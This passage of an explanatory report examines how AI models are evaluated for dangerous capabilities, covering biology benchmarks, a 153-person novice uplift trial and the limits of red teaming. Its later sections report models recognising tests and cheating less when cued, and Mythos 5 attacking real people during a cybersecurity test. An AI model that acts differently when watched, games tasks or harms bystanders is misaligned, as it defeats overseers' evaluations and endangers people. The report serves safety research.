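Such findings influence the terms of release. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the higher of its two biological thresholds, the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon. It still restricted access to some of the model's biological research abilities, as it had with Mythos 5. The earlier model had been harder to classify, and Anthropic called that decision "a much less clear judgment" than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the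 same biology restrictions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, does similar work from outside the companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute tests models before and after release and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists. Developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards.

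Mental health also needs specialist testers, because a lay tester may not notice that a kind answer is clinically dangerous. Answers in this field are particularly hard to grade, even for specialists. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers for Jafari and colleagues agreed least about suicide and self-harm, so a panel of one or two could easily give the wrong impression.

### Benchmarks on biological risk

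Question benchmarks are the easiest evidence about biological risk to collect, and their results look the most alarming. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that involve images, experts averaged 0.221 out of 1 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer planning tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 for each.

Small differences between models on the virology test mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking. Anthropic also plans to drop a third automated test, on DNA design, because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work in reality.

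### A trial with 153 novices

A high score shows that a model has knowledge, but not that a beginner could use that knowledge at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

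All 153 participants first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters removed. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Participants were given goals and had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

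The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.76).

The other results lean slightly towards the AI group:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
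| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only one of the two cell-growing results, the one for regular attenders, was significant, and it was one of many comparisons. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). AI may therefore have helped somewhat, or not at all, but a threefold gain on the average task looks unlikely.

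The trial was too small to settle the main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than planned. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. It had about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17.4%.

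An average over novices also reveals little about the most capable or determined of them. Hong and colleagues checked whether some people benefited more than others, such as those with more experience of biology or of language models, and found no clear pattern. They could do this only for the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the harder ones.

Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. This finding bears on how to read expert exercises such as Anthropic's crop exercise, in which seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. They may have been right, but showing that would require a comparison group.

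### Did the three kinds of evidence agree?

By mid-2025, leading models outscored experts on several biology benchmarks, yet novices who used such models in the trial did no better on its main outcome than novices who did not. These results are compatible because a benchmark supplies a precise question in expert language, while the novices had to think of the questions themselves. Some of the work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

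The novices' inexperience was only part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The benchmarks had therefore overstated both how good the advice was in practice and how well a beginner could apply it.

Expert probing and the trial led to similar conclusions about who benefits. The specialists who tested Mythos 5.1 noticed that its mistakes went uncorrected when the user, like a novice, didn't know enough to object. The agreement is only loose because the experts and the novices used models about a year apart.

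| Evidence | What it measures | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | What a model knows | Whether anyone can put the answers to use |
| Expert probing | How much help a specialist gets with an open-ended problem | Anything the specialists don't try |
| Trial with novices | What beginners achieve with and without the model | Rare successes, and models released since |

The trial is weak evidence about current models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same work, which removes one of the obstacles the novices faced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder.

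Trials that skip the laboratory are easier to repeat with each new model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices could use several models together on computer-based tasks. Anthropic ran a trial of virology protocols for Mythos Preview, an earlier model. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of that model's system card, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 among people who used Mythos Preview as an agent. That is a large gain, but a better protocol on paper would not necessarily have led to more successes in the laboratory.

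### What if the experts find nothing?

Red teaming has no agreed standard for how many experts to use, how long they should work or what result should stop a release. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biological threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what number would have crossed it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls such decisions largely "vibe checks", because models keep reaching the top of the formal tests.

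The complaint is fair. If the two favourable chemists each gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, the panel's average was 2, and replacing the third chemist with one who agreed with them would have raised it to 3. Developers could partly address the complaint by publishing in advance which ratings would change their decision, much as Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began.

A second objection is that nobody knows how much of the danger a team has covered. The upper bound that a clean record gives for random samples doesn't apply, because experts choose what to try. Two teams that work separately can at least provide a rough estimate. Suppose that one team finds 12 faults and another finds 10, and that 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults there are, which makes the total

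12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams found 16 different faults between them, so about 4 remain. This estimate is probably too low, since both teams tend to miss faults that are hard to find. If the two lists had only one fault in common, the estimated total would be 120, and the developer would know that most of the faults had not been found.

Separate teams also need to be independent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on behalf of METR. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They disclosed all this, so readers can judge the review for themselves, but reading a company's report is a much weaker check than testing its model.

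A finding of no failures is more meaningful when it comes with the number of hours experts spent looking. AISI measures how long its testers need to find a general way round a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement, reports that this time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The increase is a real improvement, and reporting it is more informative than saying that the testers succeeded, which they did with every system. But if the starting time was ten minutes, a 40-fold increase is still less than seven hours, or one working day for a determined specialist.

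Developers can also turn each finding into a repeatable test, as the patent lawyer did with missing negations. Such a test covers only known faults, so it can't replace new probing. Mowshowitz doubts that even the current exercises would reveal a model's sudden leap in advance.

### Models that recognise tests

All these methods depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. A model that recognises the test might behave better or hide an ability, then act differently after release. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, warns that this undermines the evidence from evaluations, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

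AI models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a UK government test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined figures that Anthropic obtained by looking at the internal workings of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

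A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

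If a model recognises a share a of its tests, the measured failure rate is

a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate in ordinary use)

Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time in ordinary use and 7% when it recognises a test, and it recognises 96% of tests. The measured rate would be 0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34%, or 8.1%, less than a quarter of the rate in ordinary use. More test items wouldn't remove this bias. These numbers come from different experiments, so the result is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2.

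Models can also recognise an expert's probes as tests, perhaps more easily than benchmark questions if the probes are unusually dramatic. But recognition weakens bad results less than good ones. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

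Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Anthropic's four incidents support this advice because those models had also been told they were in a simulation, but the systems they entered were real.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Their training might have improved, or they might have detected that they were being tested.

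### Do probes that resemble ordinary use help?

Probes that look like ordinary work should be harder to recognise as tests. The patent lawyer's spot check already has this advantage, because a claim from a real file contains no hint of a test. Safety probes are harder to disguise, since they usually need a temptation or a dangerous request, and both are rare in ordinary work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. It did so most often in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown.

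Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and this let them act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. By October, AISI had resumed most of its testing, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These limits protect outsiders but may also make the setting look more like a test.

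Evaluators can instead measure how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by running the same task with and without a cue that it is a test, as peralice did. This is an invariance test like those in CheckList. If behaviour changes, evaluators know that their other results are too favourable, but the true rate in ordinary use remains uncertain because the model may suspect a test even without the cue.

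The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged release and live monitoring. Suppose the chatbot with one dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations goes first to a small group who hold 50,000 conversations a day, so that it gives a dangerous answer about once every two days. Each of these answers could harm someone, and the company will learn from them only if its monitoring recognises the danger. If it does, the company has a chance to fix the fault before ten million daily conversations produce a hundred dangerous answers a day.
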